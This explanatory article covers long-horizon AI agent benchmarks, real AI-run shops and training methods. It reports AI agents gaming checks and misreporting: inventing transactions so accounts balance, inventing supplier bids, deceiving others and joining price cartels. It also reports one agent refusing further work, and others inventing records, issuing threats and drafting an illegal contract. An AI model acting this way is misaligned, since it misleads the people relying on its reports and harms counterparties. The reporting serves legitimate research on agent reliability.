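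In a run of about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook the error for a system failure and announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime, then refused to do any more work. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in ordinary sentences instead of making them, and made no working call for about 1,300 messages.

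Several obstacles combine here. The initial mistake was an ordinary misreading, which treated an expected delivery date as proof of delivery. Haiku's belief that the goods had not come was a stale assumption, true when the model checked but false soon afterwards. Sonnet's collapse looks more like state drift that accumulated in its message history, where each new email treated the closure as fact because an earlier one had announced it. The daily fee then used up Haiku's money, so resource exhaustion was a result of the collapse and not its cause.

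None of this took months to develop. Haiku's sales stopped after eight days on average, and a training episode with a simulated clock could include a first delivery within minutes. The long run was more useful for showing whether the agent would recover. Early on, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to fill the machine. It then restocked and made some sales.

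After about 120 simulated days, all the models used their tools much less each day. o3-mini made money at first, then spent long stretches skipping from one morning to the next while the fee reduced its earnings. This looks more like an obstacle that takes time to appear, although some of the drop in the averages only reflects runs that had already ended.

### Whether a full context window was to blame

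Models tend to get worse as their input grows, so Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's 30,000-token context window filled with the day its sales stopped. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before. When the researchers varied the window for GPT-4o mini, agents with larger windows did worse, and performance still declined with only 10,000 tokens.

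The correlation is weak evidence on its own, because nine averages are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.75. The timing of the collapses is more convincing. If a growing input had caused them, they should have happened while the input was growing, but Sonnet's mostly didn't.

This does not fully rule out memory as a cause. Once the window is full, the harness drops the oldest text, so on day 100 the agent cannot see what it learned on day 30 unless it wrote that down and looks it up. Sonnet wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day and never read one back. Lost information may therefore have contributed to the late stagnation. The comparison of dates can't detect this, because the agent keeps losing information until the run ends.

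### A simulated year in 2026

Andon Labs has since made the test longer and harder. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a version that lasts a simulated year, in which some suppliers act against the agent's interests, deliveries can arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money the agent holds at the end, averaged over five runs.

Scores have risen quickly. Early in 2026, Futurism reported averages of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, from the same $500 start. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported a record average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic describes that year as one of competitive operation, so the set-up may differ from the earlier one. Andon Labs estimates, by calculation and not from a person playing, that a strong human strategy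 could earn about $63,000. That would put Opus 5 at 18% of the human level.

The early collapses seem to have become rare among the leading models. A stalled machine earns nothing and still incurs its fee, so an average of $8,000 or $11,000 is hard to reach if most runs stop selling within weeks. The new version also deliberately includes late deliveries, the problem that set off the collapses in 2025. Still, one of the five runs behind an average could have stalled.

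The problems people now report are different. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 invented supplier bids on its way to the record. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models deceived others in pursuit of a higher balance. Andon Labs found no such deception by Opus 4.8, which still took part in price cartels, though less often, and scored worse. The score may therefore reward a willingness to cheat as well as the ability to keep a business in order, so a higher score is not clear evidence that a model handles slow-developing obstacles better.

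Other researchers have built similar simulations of a supermarket, single online shops and a group of up to four online shops that share a warehouse. *AutoVend* (2026), which adds a simulation of vending machines at several sites, points out that a final outcome reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Business Arena, one of the shop simulations, addresses this by tracing gains and losses to individual actions. Vending-Bench 2 instead scores agents on a single balance, which is easy to compare between models but hard to connect to any particular obstacle.

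### Mistakes carried forward in accounts and code

Accumulated state drift is easier to see in bookkeeping, because each month's accounts start from the previous month's balances. In 2025 Penrose, an accounting software start-up, built a test called AccountingBench from the real records of a software company. Each month, the agent had to categorize the transactions, match the books against the bank's figures and close the accounts, and Penrose compared the results with those of a professional accountant. The strongest models' results were close to the accountant's in the first months but far off by the end of the year.

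The agents had to pass checks that compared their books with outside balances, but this did not stop the drift. Some models passed by pulling in unrelated transactions or inventing new ones until the totals matched. This hid errors that a person could otherwise have seen, and the next month began from the false balance. The stock agent could similarly mark a missing delivery as received to make its inventory add up. The models date from mid-2025, so the test is better evidence of how such errors spread than of what agents can do now.

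Programmers face a similar problem when each addition to a program makes the next one harder. SlopCodeBench tests this by having an agent extend its own earlier code as the requirements grow. Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, has a leaderboard for a version with 36 problems and 196 checkpoints, or five to six rounds per problem on average. The leaderboard includes models released as recently as September 2026.

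| Model and effort setting | "Core" checkpoints solved | "Iso" | "Strict" | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest | 71% | 32% | 14% | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest | 69% | 32% | 16% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 66% | 29% | 15% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 74% | 30% | 14% | 0.70 |

Judging by their names, "core" probably counts only the main tests for a new feature, "iso" counts all the tests for the current round in isolation, and "strict" adds the tests from earlier rounds. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the current round's tests at 63 checkpoints, but also passed the earlier rounds' tests at only 28 of them. At the other 35, the agent had either broken something that used to work or never repaired an old fault. A test that started each round from clean code would miss both kinds of accumulated state drift.

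Whether messy code causes these failures is less clear. Snorkel AI describes erosion as a measure of code bloat. GPT-6 Astra's code was much less bloated at its highest setting than at medium, but the model passed the strict standard at only 3 more of the 196 checkpoints. Perhaps five or six rounds are too few for bloat to matter, or the measure may miss what makes a program hard to extend.

### Events that do not wait for the agent

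Nothing changes in the coding test while the agent works, but in Gaia2, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, events happen on a schedule whether or not the agent acts. The agent operates a simulated smartphone with email, messages and a calendar. For example, a friend may cancel after the agent has booked a table. The clock keeps running while the model composes its next action, and if the agent chooses to wait, the simulation jumps ahead to the next event.

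This exposes a difficulty that Vending-Bench cannot, because its clock moves by a fixed amount for each tool call, however long the model thinks. In Gaia2, models that reasoned at length missed deadlines in time-sensitive tasks, and they did much better when thinking used up no simulated time. Gaia2 tests how agents handle changing circumstances, but its tasks are short. Reacting to a dinner cancellation the agent has just been told about is easier than suspecting that a price it saw three weeks ago has changed.

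*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* also includes environments that change midway. It lengthens tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by inserting necessary steps or joining several independent tasks. In more than 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, success dropped sharply after a few additions, earliest on website tasks. Some of the drop is expected from the added length alone, since each added step or task is another chance to fail.

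The researchers then used a language model to sort the failures into seven types. The table sets their types against the four obstacles.

| Type of failure | Example | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Someone renames the columns of a database and the agent keeps using the old names | Changing circumstances, which produce a stale assumption |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and all later analysis reuses it | Accumulated state drift |
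| Memory limitation | Notices about who owns a file drop out of the context window | Resource exhaustion |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent breaks a rule that is still in its context | None, since the rule still holds and the window still contains it |
| Instruction, planning and false-assumption errors | The agent assumes that every table records a creation date | None, since these can happen in the first minute |

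The researchers regard accumulated errors, memory limits and forgetting as mainly problems of long tasks, whereas agents also fail to notice changes in their environment during short ones. This supports the idea that agents can learn to notice changes without long episodes.

The study does not establish how much each obstacle matters. It attributes 72.5% of failures to what happened during the run and 27.5% to the agent's design, but the larger group mixes environment changes and accumulated errors with planning mistakes and misread instructions. The labels are also uncertain. On a sample of 40 failures, the judge model agreed with one human expert at κ = 0.84, but two human experts agreed at only κ = 0.61, so the judge may have learned one person's way of separating the categories.

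### Outdated facts in plain view

In the database example, the agent never looked at the new column names. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* measures a different failure, "state drift", in which an outdated assumption persists even though the current fact is in the model's context.

In the paper's first test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 306 questions from an existing set about long conversations. It was given all the passages it needed but got 36 wrong. Judge models from two families both attributed 16 of the 36 errors, about 5% of all the questions, to outdated or incomplete facts. Human annotators applied this label less often, so the true share is probably lower. The label fitted 10 of 14 failures on questions that combined several conversations, but only 2 of 8 on questions about a single updated fact. The samples are small, but they suggest that models have more trouble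 working out the consequences of an update than noticing it.

To study this in a controlled setting, the researchers wrote 234 conversations spread over many sessions, in which facts and decisions change. A program works out the correct answer to the final question by replaying the changes in order, and also works out the answer a careless reader would give. Suppose the stock agent's supplier charges $4 for a part, and an early message gives the cost of 1,000 parts as $4,000. The price later rises to $5. A reader who answers $4,000 may have seen the new price but has not updated the total.

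With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 15% of the questions correctly and chose the answer a careless reader would give 64% of the time. GPT-5.4-Nano, the best model given the full text, answered 28% correctly. The conversations were only about 3,000 to 15,000 tokens long, so they fit easily in the models' context windows. The models did well on questions where the old answer was still right, as would be expected if they tend to stick with whatever they read first.

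These rates overstate how often the problem would occur in ordinary work, because the researchers designed every conversation as a trap. In some traps, the conversation never updates the correct value but mentions a competing one more often, so those errors are not stale assumptions. The tests used small, cheap models with reasoning turned off. Turning it on did not help on a different set of 50 questions, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest benefit.

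The remedy was a prompt that told the model to list every value a fact had held, in order, and to recalculate anything that depended on it before answering. This raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points, depending on the memory system that supplied the text. A control prompt of the same length, which asked for relevant details without tracking changes, accounted for part of the gain, and the remaining 15 to 32 points came from the tracking. This favors the AI laboratories' bet on short practice, since an agent could learn this habit from a few thousand tokens. But here the agent never has to look for the new fact.

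### What a simulated clock leaves out

Some simulations contain no working agent. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects from 847 simulated workflows that task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6% when groups of cooperating agents drift from their original behavior, and that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These figures follow from assumptions about how agents behave and do not measure any agent's performance. Even the expert judgments of correctness were synthetic. A reader could easily mistake the figures for field data, because the paper's list of limitations refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months.

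Even with a real model inside, a simulation contains only the changes that its designers thought of. The first Vending-Bench simulated customers with a formula that responded to prices and the weather, so they could not complain or bargain. Andon Labs added refund demands and hostile suppliers to the second version, which drew on experience with real deployments. In a real office shop that Anthropic set up with an AI shopkeeper, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, which the customers in the first Vending-Bench could not have done. A high score in a simulator is evidence that an agent can handle the changes the designers included, and designers tend to add more only after something has gone wrong in practice.

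The simulated agent also does not really wait. In Vending-Bench, waiting overnight is one tool call, after which the same program continues with the same recent text in the model's context. An agent that waits three weeks for a real delivery may have to shut down and restart from its notes, perhaps with an expired password or a newer version of the model. Wholesalers in the first Vending-Bench also replied by the next morning, so the agent got no practice at judging how long to wait before sending a reminder.

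Speeding up the simulated clock also doesn't give the software more real running time. Faults that build up as software runs, such as memory leaks or a growing log file, have only the real hours of the run to develop. The longest Vending-Bench run simulated 222 days in perhaps ten hours, about half the time it took for the Patriot battery's clock error to grow large enough for the battery to lose a target.

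## Agents left running for days or weeks in real settings

Agents running real businesses face waits and surprises that a simulated clock leaves out. Andon Labs, which built Vending-Bench, has put AI agents in charge of several small businesses since 2025, and these are among the best-documented cases of agents working on one job for weeks or months. People stepped in to help in every case, so a business's survival is only partial evidence of the agent's ability.

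### A month in an office shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month according to Futurism. They called the experiment Project Vend and the agent Claudius. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, answered customers in the office chat and emailed requests for more supplies. Anthropic gave it note-taking tools because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window.

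Many of Claudius's mistakes could have happened early in its run. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

Claudius did not keep to its decision to stop offering discounts. It had offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic calls learning and memory "substantial challenges" in this phase, but it also suspects that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. Better notes would help with memory but do little about that willingness.

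On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. It then wrote notes about a fictitious meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained the confusion as a joke.

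The invented meeting is a small case of accumulated state drift, since a false entry had got into the records the agent relied on. This entry happened to coincide with a return to normal work, but an invented payment could have done lasting damage. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, so it is unclear whether the run's length mattered. The set-up had also misled Claudius about some things, including whether it was communicating by email or chat.

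### A second phase with more structure

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that over the following months, Anthropic and Andon Labs replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote its instructions and gave it more tools. Claudius could now keep customer records in a database, open suppliers' websites in a browser and set itself reminders. The inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

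Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. As a result, it quoted higher prices and longer waits, but they were more realistic. The habit of checking came from the instructions, since Anthropic had not trained the model to run a shop.

It is unclear how much the newer models contributed to the better results, because the instructions, tools and customers changed too. Anthropic notes that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts. It also kept adjusting the set-up, so the phases were not clearly separated. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), these new, determined customers manipulated the agent into giving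 away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt.

Claudius also got a manager in this phase, a second agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and decided whether customers got special treatment. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole price of an item. Cash turned down more than a hundred requests for leniency and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic attributes this partly to both agents running on the same underlying model and having the same blind spots.

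In one status message, Cash reported revenue so far of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, with $12,287.25 remaining. Those two figures add up to $14,936.45, so at least one was wrong. The $63.55 discrepancy is harmless in itself, but the message was meant to direct Claudius's work, and such errors can accumulate when one agent plans from another's reports.

The two agents also drifted from their goals when unsupervised. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the pair had spent all night exchanging escalating messages about "eternal transcendence". One message gave the length of a session as 12 hours and 47 minutes. Stricter instructions eventually stopped this. Hours of uninterrupted running are therefore a poor measure of useful work.

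### A forgotten attendance policy

On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent named Luna. Luna had $100,000, a bank card and instructions to make a profit. It chose the merchandise, interviewed job applicants by video call and set the work schedule. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* identifies Luna's model as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Luna wrote an attendance policy after the store opened and then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the problem continued for months. As The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports, Andon Labs finally asked Luna to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out.

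The policy was evidently still in Luna's memory, but Luna failed to retrieve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar weakness in Vending-Bench, where it wrote daily summaries and never read them back. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, sees a broader problem in that agents often fail to act without a direct prompt. Training may contribute to this, because each task in the published recipes begins with a prompt stating what to do, which gives agents little practice at noticing when something nobody mentioned has become a problem. Repeated lateness is a typical example, because no single late arrival calls for a decision.

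Luna may also have been too lenient. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes an incident in July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5. An employee warned that they would be half an hour late, then opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". A manager could see that this was a problem without remembering a policy, so better memory would probably not have helped.

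Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, drawing on the *New York Times*, adds that Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop unstaffed and forced it to close. Luna responded to 27 late arrivals with reassurance. The Free Press Journal, by contrast, reports that Luna gave the dismissed worker repeated warnings and extra training. An employee told the *Times*, "She forgets things," and said she had to "boss the boss" more than usual. So the staff were making up for the agent's forgetfulness, though its leniency may have had another cause.

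Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal case with seven leading models. Unlike the live shop, a replay gives every model the same history. But to test whether a model notices a problem, the replay must start before anyone has mentioned it.

Luna's budget is running out too slowly for the problem to fit within any training episode in the published recipes. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), a little over $60,000 was left after five months, and the shop had taken in about $20,000. At that pace the money would last seven or eight more months, but the lease runs for three years. Luna made some poor decisions, such as charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. But the rent is $7,500 a month, and five months of it came to nearly twice the shop's revenue, so a good human manager might have lost money there too.

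### A café after two weeks and after six months

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the spring of 2026 and put an agent named Mona in charge. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on Mona's first orders. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the odder purchases on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame.

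None of these mistakes needed time to develop. Mona could have asked about the stove on the first day, and a short episode with a simulated kitchen could teach an agent to check what equipment it has. The spoiled tomatoes come closer to a long-horizon obstacle, since the problem appeared only after they had sat in the café for a while.

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared about two weeks after the café opened. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reported in November that most days brought fewer than ten purchases. On many of those days, running the model cost as much as the café earned, or more. The early customers may have been curious visitors, in which case Mona faced a change in circumstances that a two-week trial would have missed. We can't tell from this change whether a different manager would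 have kept the customers.

### How much people helped

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the first vending machine as an attempt by Andon Labs to let an agent run a business without human input. In practice, people did much of the work and corrected some of the agents' most serious mistakes.

| Business | Length of run | Work that people did | How people corrected the agent |
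|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop, first phase | 1 month | Restocked the shop and played the part of the wholesaler | Pointed out mistakes in the office chat |
| Office shop, second phase | Several months | Delivered goods, stacked shelves and checked purchases | Stopped an illegal contract, overturned a false election of a new chief executive and rewrote instructions |
| San Francisco shop | 5 months by September 2026 | Staffed the shop and helped with permits | Told Luna to look up its own policy and stepped in over labour law |
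| Stockholm café | About 6 months by November 2026 | Worked as baristas | Explained what the kitchen could not do |

The contract in the second row was an agreement to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance. A 1958 US law bans such contracts, and neither Claudius nor Cash objected until an employee mentioned the law. Anthropic concludes that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", partly for physical work and partly to get them out of trouble with customers.

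Human correction can make a project last much longer. Suppose an agent has an independent 5% chance each day of making a mistake that would ruin the project. Without help, it would get through 30 days with probability $0.95^{30}$, or about 21%. If people catch nine out of ten of those mistakes, the daily risk falls to 0.5% and the chance of lasting 30 days rises to about 86%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why we can learn little about an agent from a month of successful operation unless we know how often people rescued it.

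Anthropic's two reports mention many interventions but give neither a total nor the usual time between them. Counting them would also require a clear definition, because a restocking visit is not a rescue, but reminding Luna of its own policy probably was.

Even the time between interventions would not measure continuous work, because long-running agents often spend most of their time waiting. In a cost example from Cloudflare, the agents are active 1% of the time. At that rate, an agent deployed for six months would be active for less than two days.

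An agent that starts up, reads its notes, handles one message and shuts down again is doing something close to a short training episode. The main difference is that each session inherits whatever the earlier ones left in the records. A month of short sessions therefore tests how well an agent uses those records more than how long it can keep working without a break.

### What the harness remembers

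When an agent sleeps between sessions, the harness has to preserve its work. A common way to do this is durable execution, in which the software records the result of each step that involves the outside world. If the program crashes, it restarts from the beginning but reads the results of completed steps from the record instead of repeating them. An agent that had already obtained quotes, won approval and ordered a part would resume waiting for the delivery. The harness reconstructs this progress, so the model doesn't need to remember it.

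This largely removes the danger that a restarted agent will order the same part twice. However, the supplier may accept an order just before the crash, and the harness must then retry with no record of whether the first attempt worked. Ordinary software handles this by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the receiver can recognize and ignore a duplicate.

Language models complicate that method. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that the model may write the request again from scratch. The second version can differ in content or wording, so its key may not match the one calculated from the original, and the supplier would then treat it as a new order. A designer can avoid this by tying the key to the step in the process instead of the text the model writes.

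Durable execution also preserves mistakes. If the harness recorded a price on Monday, it will return the same price after a crash on Thursday, even if the supplier has since raised it. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* lists this problem under the heading "Durable is not the same as correct", along with results that the agent never sees and program code that changes during a task. Luna's attendance policy shows a related limit, since the document was in storage but the agent did not open it.

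Other harnesses are designed to prevent drift. *LemonHarness Technical Report* describes one that confines file changes, software installations and temporary files to a single workspace and logs them. SABER, a study the report draws on, gives some support for focusing on such actions. It found that actions that change the environment make up only 14–18% of an agent's steps, but one mistake among them lowers the odds of success by 57–82%, compared with 7–15% for a mistake in any other step.

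LemonHarness also manages time for the model. It shows the remaining budget at every turn and divides the task into phases for exploring, building and checking. In the last tenth of the time, it instructs the model to preserve its work and make no further changes. An agent could learn to do this through training, and the earlier recipes with fixed time limits give it some incentive to. But when the harness gives the instruction, we can't tell from a good result whether the agent has learned to do this itself.

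On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, this harness succeeded in 376 of 445 attempts with GPT-5.3-Codex and 385 with the stronger GPT-5.5. That gain of 2 percentage points is smaller than the differences of up to 9 points between repeated rounds with the same model and harness. Changing the model apparently made little difference here, but measuring the harness's contribution would also require running the same model in a plainer harness. The tasks are short, so the result provides little evidence about work that lasts for weeks.

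There is also some direct evidence that training matters. OpenAI explains in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it limited internal use of a long-running model from the start, paused access after failures that its earlier evaluations had not captured, and later restored limited access with new safeguards. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained for this skill followed them for longer. OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, but the result suggests that models forget instructions partly because of a gap in training, which a company can close by training for the problem directly.

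### Where errors enter

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and found that the error that led to the failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run. One might expect that error to come later if slow obstacles caused most failures. The most common errors were poor decisions by agents that had adequate information (42%) and made-up facts or results (26%). Another study the paper cites, of 1,794 runs by coding agents, also found that the first error usually came early and its symptoms much later.

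An early error can still have slow consequences. In 68 of the failed runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of these runs, and in 19 others an agent acknowledged it but carried on. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, as when Claudius renounced discounts and then offered them again. None of the responses fully removed the error.

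A harness could have repaired 35 of the 95 runs just by restoring the agent's saved state from before the error. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restarted agent would have repeated it. The study favours checks by an independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored. Claudius's manager had the authority to act as such a judge, but it ran on the same model as Claudius.

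The study only partly separates model faults from harness faults. In one group of 58 failed runs, the model provider's content filter crashed the coordinating agent in 26. In 25 of those, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the runs blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25, so a harness fault can easily be mistaken for a model error. Some of these runs may already have gone wrong before the crash, so these counts don't measure the share of failures that the harness caused.

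The location of the errors is less certain than the number of crashes, which came from a simple text search. A language model identified where each error entered, and no human checked a sample of its answers. In 59% of the runs where its choice could be compared with human labels, it was within one step of the point the labellers had considered decisive. Nearly all the runs were short, with a median of 33 steps in one group and 9 in another. They took place in sandboxes and mostly involved answering questions, and in 92 of the 95 no agent changed anything in an outside system. They could therefore hardly have included errors caused by slow changes, such as a price that changed over three weeks.

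### Which runs become known

Public accounts of long runs are skewed toward successes, because companies have much more reason to announce an impressive project than one they abandoned after four days. In the earlier example, about 21 of every 100 agents without human help would get through a month. If only those 21 projects became known, agents would appear to succeed nearly every time.

Reports from the shops have a different bias, because Andon Labs' business is testing AI systems and it has an interest in publishing instructive failures. Anecdotes about eggs and onion contracts also spread more widely than reports of correctly filed orders. They show that a failure can happen, but they are little help in estimating how often without a count of the routine decisions that went well. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines, six models, more than 500 users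 and just over $14,000 in total sales. That is about $2,000 per machine, so a few unusual customers could have shaped much of what the agents experienced.

The study of where errors enter is also limited because it includes only failed runs. Agents may overlook contradictory evidence just as often in successful runs, where the mistake may not matter or a later step may correct it. Without successful runs to compare against, a builder cannot tell from the 72% figure how dangerous an ignored warning is.

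## Training environments built to include long-horizon obstacles

Real shops contain obstacles that take a long time to appear, but they can't serve as ordinary training environments because nobody can run the same five months 64 times and compare the results. Several research groups have tried to fit parts of long work into episodes that a trainer can repeat. Some link tasks so that later ones depend on earlier ones, or let an agent keep its notes between tasks. Others simulate time faster than it passes, or use a task too long to fit in the context window. A trainer could also start episodes in workspaces that already have a long history of use, or train directly on the experience of deployed agents.

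### Chains of dependent problems

A chained environment joins several tasks so that later ones need the results of earlier ones. The clearest experiments use mathematics problems, which are easy to join and to check. *R-HORIZON* (2025) starts from existing problems with whole-number answers. A language model finds a number needed to solve each problem, and the software replaces it with a formula based on the previous problem's answer.

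The first problem in one such chain is to count the starting pile sizes for which the second player can force a win in a game where two players take tokens from a pile. The answer is 809. The next problem describes a walk that takes "the previous answer minus 805" hours, which is 4. A model that gets this count wrong also gets the wrong walking time and carries the error into the third problem.

Most of the 25 models tested did much worse on chains than on single problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest, but only 24.6% of five-problem chains. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 51% of the chains. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 69% of five-problem chains from the 2024 contest, close to the 72% that independent errors would give, so chaining does not always add difficulty beyond that of the separate problems.

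*R-HORIZON* then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on single problems or on chains. The table gives the percentage solved after training. A chain counts as solved only if every answer in it is right.

| Training data | Single problems | Chains of 2 to 8 problems | Chains of 8 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.4 | 20.1 | 11.8 |
| Single problems | 74.3 | 21.3 | 8.4 |
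| Chains of 2 | 76.1 | 36.5 | 21.4 |
| Chains of 4 | 73.7 | 43.2 | 50.6 |

Training on single problems improved single-problem accuracy by eight points but barely changed performance on chains. Training on chains of four generalized to chains of eight. Part of what the model learned may have been to finish all the problems. Before training, models often stopped after answering only some of them and spent too many tokens on the early ones. Chain training led to shorter answers and a more even use of tokens. Dividing effort over a long job is useful, but it is a different skill from keeping track of a changing state.

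The experiment's default of rewarding only the last answer also had a flaw. Models sometimes solved the final problem after getting an earlier one wrong, which should have been impossible. *R-HORIZON* suggests that the models had seen the original problems and remembered the missing numbers. Rewarding a chain of two only when both answers were right raised the score on chains from 36.5% to 40.2%.

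Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, built similar chains from primary-school arithmetic and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five. They argue that chains need skills beyond solving each part. If $p$ is the accuracy on a single problem and $s_j$ is the probability that everything is still right after problem $j$, then

$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1},$$

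where $\sigma_j$ measures how well the model handles the link. With independent errors, $\sigma_j$ would be 1. The starting model solved 82.8% of single problems but only 35.1% of pairs, which makes $\sigma_2$ about 0.51. The values implied for the next three links lie between 0.40 and 0.69.

After the full training, accuracy rose to 58.5% on pairs and from 3.6% to 9.8% on chains of five. Training on a random mixture of lengths with the same amount of computation gave no gain on long chains, and neither did training only on chains of five. The formula for mixed groups given earlier helps explain why. At 3.6% success, a group of eight attempts contains both a success and a failure only 25% of the time. After training on chains of up to four, success on chains of five was already 9.2%, so the figure rises to 54%. *R-HORIZON*'s own mixture of lengths worked well, perhaps because it kept only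 chains that the model was estimated to have more than a 25% chance of solving.

Chains are easy to build because they reuse existing problems and need no new answers from people. They include a mild form of accumulated state drift, since an early error spoils later work. A token limit also gives the model a little practice at rationing a resource. Chains don't expose the model to information that goes out of date or to the actions of others.

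Garg's objection to joining unrelated tasks applies to only some chains. *R-HORIZON* placed its coding problems side by side without any dependence, because linking them would have required running the code to get an answer for the next problem. In a comparison on mathematics, dependent chains were significantly harder than the same number of independent problems, which supports Garg's distinction between length and dependence. But only one number changes in these dependent chains, and the model still faces the same questions in the same order. In Garg's example of an agent that investigates a fault through dashboards and logs, one misread result changes which evidence the agent looks for next.

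### Notes that carry over between tasks

A persistent environment keeps its state from one task to the next. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar setup built at Alibaba. The agent solves several related tasks in a row, and after each one it rewrites a short note to itself, which the software adds to the instructions for the next task.

In the main game, the agent crosses a frozen lake full of holes by choosing among buttons A, B, C and D. Each button moves it in one direction, but the software shuffles the directions for every new environment and does not reveal them. If there are holes on three sides of the starting square, an agent that doesn't know the buttons falls in on its first move three times out of four. Skill on a single map can't prevent this, so the agent has to learn the buttons on one map and write them down for the next.

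Training runs as follows:

1. The software creates an environment with one hidden assignment of buttons and a sequence of four maps.
2. The agent attempts the first map without a note and receives a reward for success or failure.
3. It rereads the attempt and writes a note. The only direct reward here is a small one for using the right format.
4. It attempts the next map with the note in view, then rewrites the note, and so on to the fourth map.
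5. The trainer runs the same sequence several times and compares episodes at the same position.

The return for each episode is the average of its own reward and those of all later maps. Suppose one run fails on the first map but works out the buttons and succeeds on the other three, so its first episode gets a return of 0.75. Another run crosses the first map by luck, learns nothing and fails on the other three, so its first episode gets 0.25. Training therefore favours a failure that taught the agent something over a lucky success. A cut-off usually removes this incentive, because good notes help only in later tasks.

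During training, success rose from 18% to 45% on the first map and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The gap between the two, a rough measure of how much the notes help, grew from 10 to 31 percentage points. The pattern held on larger maps and in sequences of eight tasks.

Evidence that the habit transfers to other domains is weaker. An agent trained only on the lake game also improved in a simulated computer terminal and in an alchemy game, where it has to discover which elements combine. But in the terminal, it did no better on later tasks in a sequence than on early ones, so the improvement there did not come from notes. Chen, Shi and colleagues think the tasks were too loosely related for notes to help, and say the cause of the improvement needs further study. When the agent repeated the same terminal task, it did better on later attempts.

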